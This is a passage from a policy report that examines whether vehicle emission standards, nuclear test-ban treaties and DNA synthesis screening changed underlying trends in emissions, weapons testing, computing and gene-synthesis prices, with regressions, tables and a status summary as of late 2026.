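| Carbon monoxide | 90 | 3.4 | 15 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Hydrocarbons | 8.2 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.10 | about 0.02 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 | about 0.02 |

Americans now drive roughly three times as many total miles as they did in 1970, an increase of a little over 2% a year. At that rate, growth in driving would take about two centuries to cancel a 99% cut in emissions per mile. In the earlier example of the delivery drones, growth in the fleet cancelled a halving of noise within two years.

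Emissions per mile from all vehicles on the road, old and new, have fallen by an estimated 98 to 99% since the 1970s, according to the EPA's computer model of traffic. If so, total emissions have fallen by about 94 to 97%, since total driving has tripled. These estimates are less certain than the figures for new cars, which come from direct tests. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the model depends on many assumptions and that the EPA often redesigns it.

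Old cars delayed the benefit of emission standards. In Colorado in 2014, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70 to 80% of the pollution from vehicles in the state's inspection data. They were built to looser limits, and their catalytic converters had deteriorated. The average American vehicle was 6 years old in 1970 and 12 years old in 2018. Cars becoming more durable explains part of this increase, but emission standards probably contributed too, because they make new cars more expensive, which encourages people to keep old ones.

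Registration fees made the problem worse. An 18-year-old vehicle caused about $700 more pollution damage a year than a 4-year-old one, yet its owner paid about $40 less in annual fees. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that matching the fees to the damage would bring around $300 billion in benefits, mainly because more old vehicles would be scrapped. Introducing the limits of the 2000s one year earlier would have brought $20 to $30 billion in benefits.

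### How much of the fall did the standards cause?

Emissions per mile were fairly flat before the first limits and fell mostly in years when the limits tightened. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in cases where a limit applied to only some vehicles or pollutants.

California's two-year lead provided one such case. For model years 1957 to 1971, they estimated

$$\ln E_{pry} = \beta \ln S_{pry} + \eta_{pr} + \lambda_y + \varepsilon_{pry}$$

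*E* is the average emission rate of pollutant *p* in region *r* (California or the rest of the country) for model year *y*, and *S* is the limit. The η and λ terms control for pollutant, region and model year. The coefficient β is an elasticity, so a value of 0.8 means that tightening a limit by 10% lowers emissions by about 8%.

The estimate of 0.80 relies heavily on the comparison with pollutants that had no limit yet. Separate estimates without that comparison, which only compared California with other states, were lower, at 0.46 for carbon monoxide and 0.22 for hydrocarbons, and the hydrocarbon estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

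The timing of the reductions is more persuasive evidence of the standards' effect than the coefficients are. Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions fell when the limits began, in 1966 in California and in 1968 in other states. Carmakers had the necessary technology in 1966 but didn't install it in other states until two years later. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which had no limit, rose slightly, possibly because engineers had altered combustion to reduce the other two pollutants.

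Jacobsen and colleagues then compared cars with light trucks between 1982 and 2000, using new-vehicle tests and 17 million readings from Colorado's inspections. The elasticity was 0.86 for used vehicles and 0.54 for new ones. These estimates fell to 0.39 and 0.36 when they allowed cars and trucks to follow separate trends. The effect is especially clear in 1984, when the government cut the carbon monoxide limit for trucks from 18 to 10 grams per mile and left the limit for cars unchanged. Emissions from new trucks fell sharply that year, but emissions from new cars did not.

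They conclude from these results that the standards caused between 50 and 100% of the fall, measured on a logarithmic scale. A 99% fall is a reduction by a factor of 100, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is a factor of ten. So even at the low end, the standards alone would have cut emissions per mile by about 90%.

The high end is more plausible for the early decades. Engineers and regulators told the researchers that technologies that make a car nicer to drive do not clean its exhaust, and buyers had no easy way to identify clean cars, so they could hardly reward them. But the estimates are for limits that industry managed to meet. If the government had demanded a 99.5% cut in 1970, the response would probably have been weaker.

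### Did the rules produce inventions?

Lee and colleagues identified 2,098 successful patent applications that firms filed for emission controls between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around the time California (in 1988) and Congress (in 1990) ordered further cuts in emissions.

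The researchers used the estimated cost of the required equipment to measure how strict the rules were, and they controlled for the total number of automotive patents. Stricter rules were associated with more patents on emission controls in 1970–73 and 1990–93, among both carmakers and their suppliers. In 1978–81, after Congress postponed the targets, the relationship was weakly negative. Firms may have invented most when they expected a demanding limit and less once they had more time, though they may also have solved the main problems by the late 1970s.

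This evidence is weaker than the patent evidence on the ozone treaty because it lacks a comparison group. Equipment cost is also an awkward measure of how strict the standards were, because it depends partly on what firms have invented.

The 1970 Act did not specify a technology, and firms tried several. Honda and Chrysler introduced engines that burned fuel more cleanly, while Ford and General Motors developed different types of catalytic converter. The nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 grams per mile eventually pushed the industry towards the converter.

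More recent standards appear to have had similar effects. *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (2021) found that fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards were a robust driver of clean car patents between 2000 and 2016. In Europe, according to Gessner's *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, stricter carbon dioxide standards for carmakers led their suppliers to innovate more in low-emission technology.

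### Where the rest of the progress went

Exhaust standards did not stop cars from improving in other ways. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the standards did not change basic features such as horsepower and fuel economy. A separate law, passed in 1975, regulated fuel economy. The required average for new cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, and was no higher in 2005.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, asked what engineers achieved over this period. In its simpler form, the model is

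$$\ln mpg_{it} = T_t + \beta_1 \ln w_{it} + \beta_2 \ln hp_{it} + \beta_3 \ln tq_{it} + X_{it}'B + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where *w*, *hp* and *tq* are the weight, horsepower and torque of vehicle *i* in year *t*, and *X* covers features such as a diesel engine or manual gearbox. *T* measures technical progress: how much further a vehicle of the same weight and power could travel on a gallon than one built in 1980. Among cars, a 10% cut in weight went with about 4% better fuel economy, and a 10% cut in horsepower with nearly 3%.

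Fuel economy rose by 15% between 1980 and 2006, but it could have risen by almost 60% if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. Manufacturers used most of the technical progress to make vehicles bigger and more powerful. Between 1980 and 2004, the average horsepower of new cars increased by 80% and their average weight by 12%.

Buyers also switched to light trucks, which include many SUVs and have looser fuel-economy standards. Light trucks grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. Some of this was displacement, in which effort moves from a limited activity to a related one with weaker limits or none, but many buyers simply wanted larger vehicles.

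Technical progress in cars averaged 3.5% a year while the standards were tightening. Knittel's estimates imply about 1.6% a year from 1985 to 2006. So the standards may have sped up progress as well as directing it towards fuel economy. But petrol was also expensive in the early 1980s, and across the 26 years of data, progress followed petrol prices more reliably than it followed changes in the standards. These figures show no sign that regulation slowed the underlying engineering.

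Fuel economy began to improve again after 2004, and this time weight and power kept rising too. New vehicles in 2024 averaged a record 27.2 miles per gallon, 41% more than in 2004, according to the EPA's *Automotive Trends Report* (2026). Without electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles, the average would have been 25.6.

Carbon dioxide per mile fell by only 55% between 1957 and 2017, mostly in the late 1970s and the 2010s, when fuel-economy standards were tightening. No commercially viable device removes carbon dioxide from a car's exhaust the way a catalytic converter removes other pollutants, so a petrol car can emit less of it only by burning less fuel. Cutting carbon dioxide therefore competes with making cars larger and more powerful, whereas carmakers could add a converter and keep the rest of the car much the same.

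### How Volkswagen cheated

The official emissions test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed second-by-second schedule of speeds for about 30 minutes. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect this pattern. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

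Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested them again and found their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, with regulators refusing to approve its next models, the company admitted installing software to cheat the test. The scandal involved nearly 500,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide, and it cost the company $22 billion in the largest car settlement in American history.

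Independent measurements of actual emissions exposed the cheating, as they had exposed the illegal production of CFC-11. The EPA could order a recall if cars failed tests years after their sale, and recalls affected about 16% of all vehicles sold between 1975 and 2008. To avoid recalls, manufacturers typically built new cars that emitted about half of what the limits allowed. But these later tests used the same laboratory procedure, which Volkswagen's software could recognise.

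The fraud does not overturn the evidence of a large fall in emissions. Jacobsen and colleagues found that new-car tests strongly predicted the emissions of the same models in Colorado's inspections several years later. They also checked their results against roadside sensors, which measure emissions from passing traffic and which this kind of software should not affect. The sensor readings were too imprecise to confirm the size of the fall, but they supported the finding that emissions fell.

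### US rules in late 2026

The federal limits on carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides remain in force. The latest limits that Jacobsen and colleagues describe reached their final level with 2025 models, which must average no more than 0.03 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides and organic gases combined.

In February 2026 the EPA repealed all federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. It also withdrew the 2009 finding they were based on, that these gases endanger public health. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* argues that the Clean Air Act never authorised such limits. The repeal took effect on 20 April. Massachusetts, California and others have challenged it in court, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

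The repeal left the fuel-economy standards in place, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, but Congress had already cut the fine for missing them to zero in 2025.

Weakening one set of rules can affect the pollutants covered by the other, even though the two are legally separate. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing the greenhouse-gas standards for cars and power plants will also increase pollution that causes disease and death, at a cost of about $780 billion on top of the climate damage.

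Diesel trucks need a fluid to clean their exhaust, and current rules make the engine lose power if the fluid runs out. In July 2026 the EPA also proposed removing this penalty for heavy trucks while keeping the numerical limit on nitrogen oxides. Environmental groups that oppose the plan estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38% higher (NRDC, *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties*, 2026).

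## What did limits on nuclear testing stop?

The first treaty on nuclear testing, in 1963, moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, where they released far less radioactivity, but it did not limit their number. Emission limits similarly made each car cleaner without restricting driving.

Countries explode nuclear weapons in tests to learn whether a design works, how powerful it is and what damage it does. There have been more than 2,000 such explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The association's tally by country comes to 2,056:

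| Years | US | USSR/Russia | UK | France | China | Others | All, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–58 | 194 | 83 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1961–63 | 153 | 138 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1964–74 | 411 | 195 | 4 | 54 | 16 | 1 | 62 |
| 1975–90 | 259 | 299 | 17 | 135 | 20 | 0 | 46 |
| 1991–96 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1997–2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 |

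The number of tests sometimes changed sharply from year to year, which the last column doesn't show. Countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959 and a record 178 in 1962. Where they tested changed even more abruptly than how often. Through 1963, 459 of 600 tests took place in the atmosphere, under water or in space. Since then only 69 of 1,456 have, all of them French or Chinese.

A limit on nuclear testing might change four trends: the number of tests, the fallout, the power of the explosions and the quality of the weapons.

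### The pause of 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with the energy of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about two and a half times what its designers expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and calls for a test ban spread around the world.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. They had hurried to finish tests before the pause, so the total for 1958 was more than double that of 1957. The pause had no treaty or agreed inspections, and weapon designers kept working. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

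Countries averaged 74 nuclear tests a year from 1958 to 1962, compared with 55 in 1957. Unless testing would otherwise have kept growing fast, the pause only changed when the tests happened. This is a clear case of an overhang, with more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests released in 1961 and 1962.

A later pause had a similar but milder result. The Soviet Union stopped testing on its own in August 1985 and carried out no tests in 1986, while the United States carried out 14. When the United States did not join the pause, the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out 23 tests in 1987.

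### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Negotiators wanted to ban every test, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders, and in 1949 American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test within days. A deep underground explosion may leave only a tremor, and thousands of earthquakes each year produce tremors of similar size.

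Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They concluded that about 170 stations on land, plus some on ships, could detect explosions as small as 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, and the United States raised its estimate of the smallest detectable explosion to about 20 kilotons.

American theorists also pointed out that a country could muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. Rock packed closely around a device carries much of the shock wave to distant sensors, whereas a chamber greatly weakens the signal (NNSA, 2026). The United States tried decoupling in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, using a cavity left by an earlier test, and the seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than they would have been without the cavity.

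The United States proposed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for spying, but in December 1962 he offered two or three a year. The United States had once asked for about 20 and would not go below seven. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped the ban on underground tests from the treaty and reached agreement in less than two weeks.

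The two sides were only as far apart as three inspections and seven, so verification was probably not the only obstacle to a ban on underground tests. American military leaders wanted to keep testing, and they made a vigorous underground programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty in the Senate. The United States had already carried out 132 underground tests by the end of 1963, so it knew the method worked. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged 45 tests a year, nearly twice its average for 1951 to 1958. The Soviet Union exploded two devices underground before the treaty and 494 after it.

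This was displacement on a large scale, and both governments had planned it.

### What happened to fallout

The amount of carbon-14 in the air records the treaty's main success. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into this radioactive form of carbon:

$${}^{14}\mathrm{N} + n \rightarrow {}^{14}\mathrm{C} + p$$

By 1963–64, the air in the northern hemisphere contained nearly twice its natural level of carbon-14. The excess fell to about half the natural level by 1970, a quarter by 1980 and 9% by 2000, and was gone by about 2020.

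The treaty stopped the rise in atmospheric carbon-14, but it did not determine how fast the level then fell. Oceans and plants absorbed most of the excess, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which contains no carbon-14, diluted the rest. Hardly any of the excess has decayed, because carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years.

Strontium-90, which collects in bones, reflects changes in testing sooner because it drops out of the upper atmosphere within a few years. The amount reaching the ground fell by about 90% between 1963 and 1967. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from testing peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000.

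France and China did not sign the treaty, so they provide a rough comparison group. France carried out 46 more atmospheric tests and stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. China carried out 23 and stopped in 1980. The three nuclear powers that signed in 1963 never tested in the atmosphere again. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the treaty's effect, because France and China were newer nuclear powers and had more left to learn from testing. But the three signatories had been testing in the atmosphere at a record rate the year before, and no technical change explains why they all stopped permanently.

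### Checking a limit of 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. To check compliance, inspectors had to estimate an explosion's power as well as detect it, and the estimate depends on geology.

Seismologists relate the magnitude *m* of a tremor to the yield *Y*, the energy of the explosion in kilotons. Widely used formulas for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan and the American site in Nevada are approximately

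$$m_{\text{Kazakhstan}} = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

$$m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y$$

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.1 in Kazakhstan but 5.7 in Nevada, where hotter rock deep underground absorbs more of the seismic waves. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of that size would estimate its yield at well over 400 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union was cheating.

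American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating. The treaty stalled in the Senate amid these arguments during the Reagan administration, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit. The same year, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site from close by, which gave seismologists a known yield to calibrate against. The treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, with rules for on-site measurement.

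Part of the progress came from research that the earlier dispute had prompted. In the 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standard seismographs, which also gave geologists much of their evidence for plate tectonics. Analysts learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the depth of the source and the mix of seismic waves it produced. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two masses of rock slide past each other, so an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of the same magnitude.

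### Why bombs stopped getting bigger

The largest nuclear explosion in history took place on 30 October 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb designed to yield up to 100 megatons. No country has come close since, and designs for even larger bombs were never built. Missile accuracy explains this better than the 1963 test ban treaty does, even though the treaty came less than two years after the test.

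The distance at which an explosion destroys a hardened target, such as a missile silo, grows roughly with the cube root of its yield. Military analysts therefore compare warheads using

$$K = \frac{Y^{2/3}}{C^2}$$

where *C* is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Halving *C* has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight. The American Titan II missile of 1963 carried 9 megatons and, on public estimates, had a *C* of about 1,300 metres. A Peacekeeper warhead of 1986 had a thirtieth of the yield and a *C* of about 110 metres, so its *K* was about 14 times as high.

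Planners also found that several small warheads destroy a larger area than one big warhead with the same total yield. Eight warheads, each with an eighth of the big one's yield, together destroy twice the area.

The timing fits this account. The combined yield of the American arsenal peaked in 1960, three years before the treaty. The Soviet Union, whose missiles were less accurate, continued to deploy warheads of around 20 megatons well after signing it. If the treaty had held yields down, it should have done so in both countries.

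The ban on atmospheric tests may still have kept countries from returning to the largest bombs. Testing a 50-megaton weapon underground would have been impractical. Even for its largest underground test, of nearly 5 megatons in 1971, the United States had to drill a shaft more than a mile deep on a remote Alaskan island.

The 150-kiloton limit affected tests more than weapons. The United States set off several larger explosions in the first months of 1976, just before the limit took effect. Afterwards, designers tested powerful weapons at reduced yield and calculated how they would perform at full yield. The American B83 bomb, with a yield of 1.2 megatons, entered service in 1983, and a 475-kiloton submarine warhead followed at the end of the decade.

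### Weapon design went on improving

Underground tests helped the United States develop warheads narrow enough for several to fit on one missile, weapons with adjustable yields, and explosives that do not go off in a fire or a plane crash. They also produced the neutron bomb, which kills more by radiation than by blast. The limits of 1963 and 1974 did not visibly slow this work.

However, the record for explosive yield per kilogram of bomb weight, an older measure of progress, was set before the 1963 treaty. The American B41 bomb of 1960 released about 5 kilotons per kilogram, and no known weapon has exceeded that. Designers were approaching a physical limit and also had less use for explosive power.

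New American warhead designs became rare after testing ended in 1992. All the warheads in today's arsenal derive from designs tested before then. But the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the demand for new designs, and the factory that made plutonium cores for warheads had stopped work in 1989.

A test ban restricts newcomers more than established nuclear powers, but newcomers can still build a bomb without testing. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Advanced weapons are harder to build without tests. North Korea needed six tests to raise its yield from less than a kiloton in 2006 to well over 100 kilotons in 2017. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists agree renewed American testing would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45,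 so a ban preserves an American advantage in test data.

### The end of testing

The number of tests was already falling when governments ended them. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and protests in Kazakhstan helped close the main Soviet test site there the following year. The United States held its last test in September 1992, days before a law imposed a nine-month halt, which President Clinton later extended. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

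The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, came after the largest nuclear powers had stopped testing. Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The treaty's own effect is easiest to see in France and China. Both carried out a last series of tests while negotiators were finishing the text, stopped in 1996 and then signed. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed, carried out all ten tests since then. The absence of tests by signatories is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because a government that intends to test has good reason not to sign.

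The CTBT has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology, and it still lacks the ratifications of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Still, 188 countries have signed, and the treaty's monitoring system already works. The full system is planned to have 321 stations, which detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. But as the Arms Control Association stresses, nobody can demand a short-notice inspection until the treaty enters into force.

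### From explosions to supercomputers

Without tests, American laboratories needed another way to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. In the mid-1990s the government funded a programme for this called stockpile stewardship, which also helped win the laboratories' support for a complete test ban. The programme paid for computers, X-ray machines that photograph imploding metal, a giant laser for fusion experiments, and underground experiments with too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction.

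A weapon simulation divides the device into small cells and calculates, step by step, how pressure, heat and radiation pass between them. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so the work increases sixteenfold. Earlier programs reduced the work by treating the weapon as symmetrical and adjusting uncertain quantities until the results matched past tests. This approach is less reliable for a warhead that has aged unevenly.

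The laboratories' computing initiative started in 1995 and aimed for 100 trillion calculations a second within about ten years. Its first machine, ASCI Red, became the first computer to pass one trillion. In 2008, Los Alamos's Roadrunner became the first to pass a thousand trillion. In November 2024, Livermore's El Capitan topped the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at 1.7 million trillion calculations a second.

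The test ban clearly shifted money and talent into computing, but it is less certain that it changed the trend in computing. The speed of the top machine in the TOP500 ranking grew about 106% a year from June 1993 to June 1997, when ASCI Red first led the list, and 87% a year from then until Roadrunner led in June 2008. Weapons laboratories were already customers, since a Los Alamos machine led the first ranking in 1993. Japan's Earth Simulator, built for climate and earthquake research, led from 2002 to 2004. The programme may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but the figures show no acceleration.

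Weapons laboratories now use simulations in place of nuclear tests, but they check the programs against measurements from past explosions. Countries that ran few tests therefore have less data to check against.

### Testing policy in December 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements from senior officials left the order's meaning unclear. That year Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

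The most specific accusation is that China set off a 10-ton (0.01-kiloton) nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. NNSA describes it as a decoupled, or muffled, test. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive because, at such low yields, the monitoring system may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of muffled tests.

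The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October the US mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Tests at the lowest yields are hard to verify. Inspections would narrow that gap, but they can't start because the United States and other countries refuse to ratify the treaty.

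As a substitute, Washington has been pushing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Chinese officials denied a separate report that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. China's public position is that the consensus against testing "cannot be challenged", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

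Russia's position on nuclear testing depends on what other countries do. In September, its foreign ministry called American statements about preparing for tests a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). In November, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov acknowledged that testing might resume somewhere in the world and promised that Russia would respond if it did, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

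On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

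## Has DNA synthesis screening changed a trend?

Almost any biology laboratory can order DNA by post. The customer sends a company a sequence of bases, the four chemical letters of the genetic code, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and engineered microbes. Companies sell short single strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, and longer double-stranded pieces that can hold a whole gene.

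The same service could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York made infectious poliovirus from commercially available DNA, without using any natural virus. Around that time, some synthesis companies began to screen their orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. The company also checks that the customer is real, is not under sanctions and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

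Screening lets research continue, unlike the 1974–75 pause, when biologists stopped some gene-splicing research. It aims to deny access to a few dangerous customers without raising costs or reducing use for everyone else. If it works as intended, most trends in DNA synthesis should not change.

### Did prices change when screening began?

Carlson (2022), in *DNA Synthesis Cost Data*, published a long series of prices, gathered mostly by telephoning people in the industry. In dollars per base, it includes:

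| Year | Genes | Oligos |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 25.00 | – |
| 2003 | 4.00 | 0.15 |
| 2007 | 0.50 | – |
| 2009 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 2012 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2014 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2016 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2017 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

From 1999 to 2009 the price of synthetic genes fell by 34% a year, halving about every 20 months. From 2009 to 2014 it fell by only 17% a year. The industry's main screening protocol dates from November 2009 and the first US guidance from October 2010, so someone who used a regression to test for a break in 2009 might attribute the slowdown to screening.

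But the slowdown started before the protocol, since gene prices fell by only 12% a year from 2007 to 2009. Oligo prices also fell more slowly after 2009 than before, although the 2010 guidance did not cover oligos. Then gene prices dropped by 80% in two years, likely because of a cheaper way of making genes from oligos produced in tiny volumes on arrays. synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) describes this method. If the trend of 1999 to 2009 had continued, a base would have cost 1.4 cents in 2017, which is close to the actual 2 cents, so the series shows no lasting slowdown.

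Screening is also too cheap to have slowed the trend much. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, cites a cost of $14.04 for a human reviewer to check one customer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Even if a company repeated the human check for every order, the price would rise by at most about 20%, a one-time increase equal to five months of progress at the old rate.

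Carlson warns that companies have often sold DNA below cost, so falling prices may exaggerate technical progress. Recent list prices are higher than the 2017 figure, but they cover different products. In January 2026 the manufacturer Elegen advertised long, high-accuracy DNA from 7 cents per base pair, and CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* gives a general range of 10 to 30 euro cents per base.

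Use of synthetic DNA kept growing too. Carlson estimates that the industry's revenue hardly changed in the decade to 2022, because prices fell about as fast as demand rose. If so, companies were selling many times more DNA by 2022. The technology also became more capable, as scientists learned to assemble whole bacterial genomes from synthetic pieces.

### From a voluntary protocol to a federal policy

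According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), companies had commercial reasons to start screening. A disaster involving mail-order DNA would ruin their market, and they feared badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but the law defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. Two years later, a reporter for The Guardian embarrassed the industry by buying a small fragment of smallpox DNA.

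In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to compare orders automatically with a list of dangerous sequences, without expert review. This would have been cheaper, but critics argued that many firms already did better, and the two companies soon withdrew the plan. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol requires members to:

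- compare every order with reference databases
- have an expert review possible matches to pathogens or toxins
- verify customers
- keep records for eight years.

The US health department's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. It covered double-stranded DNA and asked companies to look for stretches of 200 bases that matched legally controlled pathogens and toxins. The 2023 revision shortened the stretch to 50 bases and added RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also covered harmful sequences from organisms that the law did not control, and asked makers of desktop synthesis machines to screen.

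In 2024, a White House framework made screening a condition of federal funding for the first time. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they followed the framework. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, researchers gave Epstein and colleagues conflicting views about which rules still applied.

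The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that grant recipients will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose their funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

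The policy is stronger than the 2024 framework because NIST will test screening systems, while the framework relied on companies' own declarations. But it will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy has a similar worry but called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

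The table shows the position elsewhere. Its sources are Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, and, for India, *India's DNA synthesis landscape*.

| Place | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal purchasing policy | Issued, taking effect in stages, for federally funded life science only |
| United States | Bills to cover all suppliers | Pending in both chambers |
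| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening policy | Some large companies screen voluntarily |
| India | Export licences for some genetic material | No duty to screen domestic orders |

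None of these places yet has a law in force that requires every supplier to screen. Older laws on dangerous pathogens, toxins and exports apply to some sequences, so a company can break the law by supplying those sequences to the wrong customer. A 2024 international technical standard includes screening, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it.

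The main US proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants it merged with a House bill and passed early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

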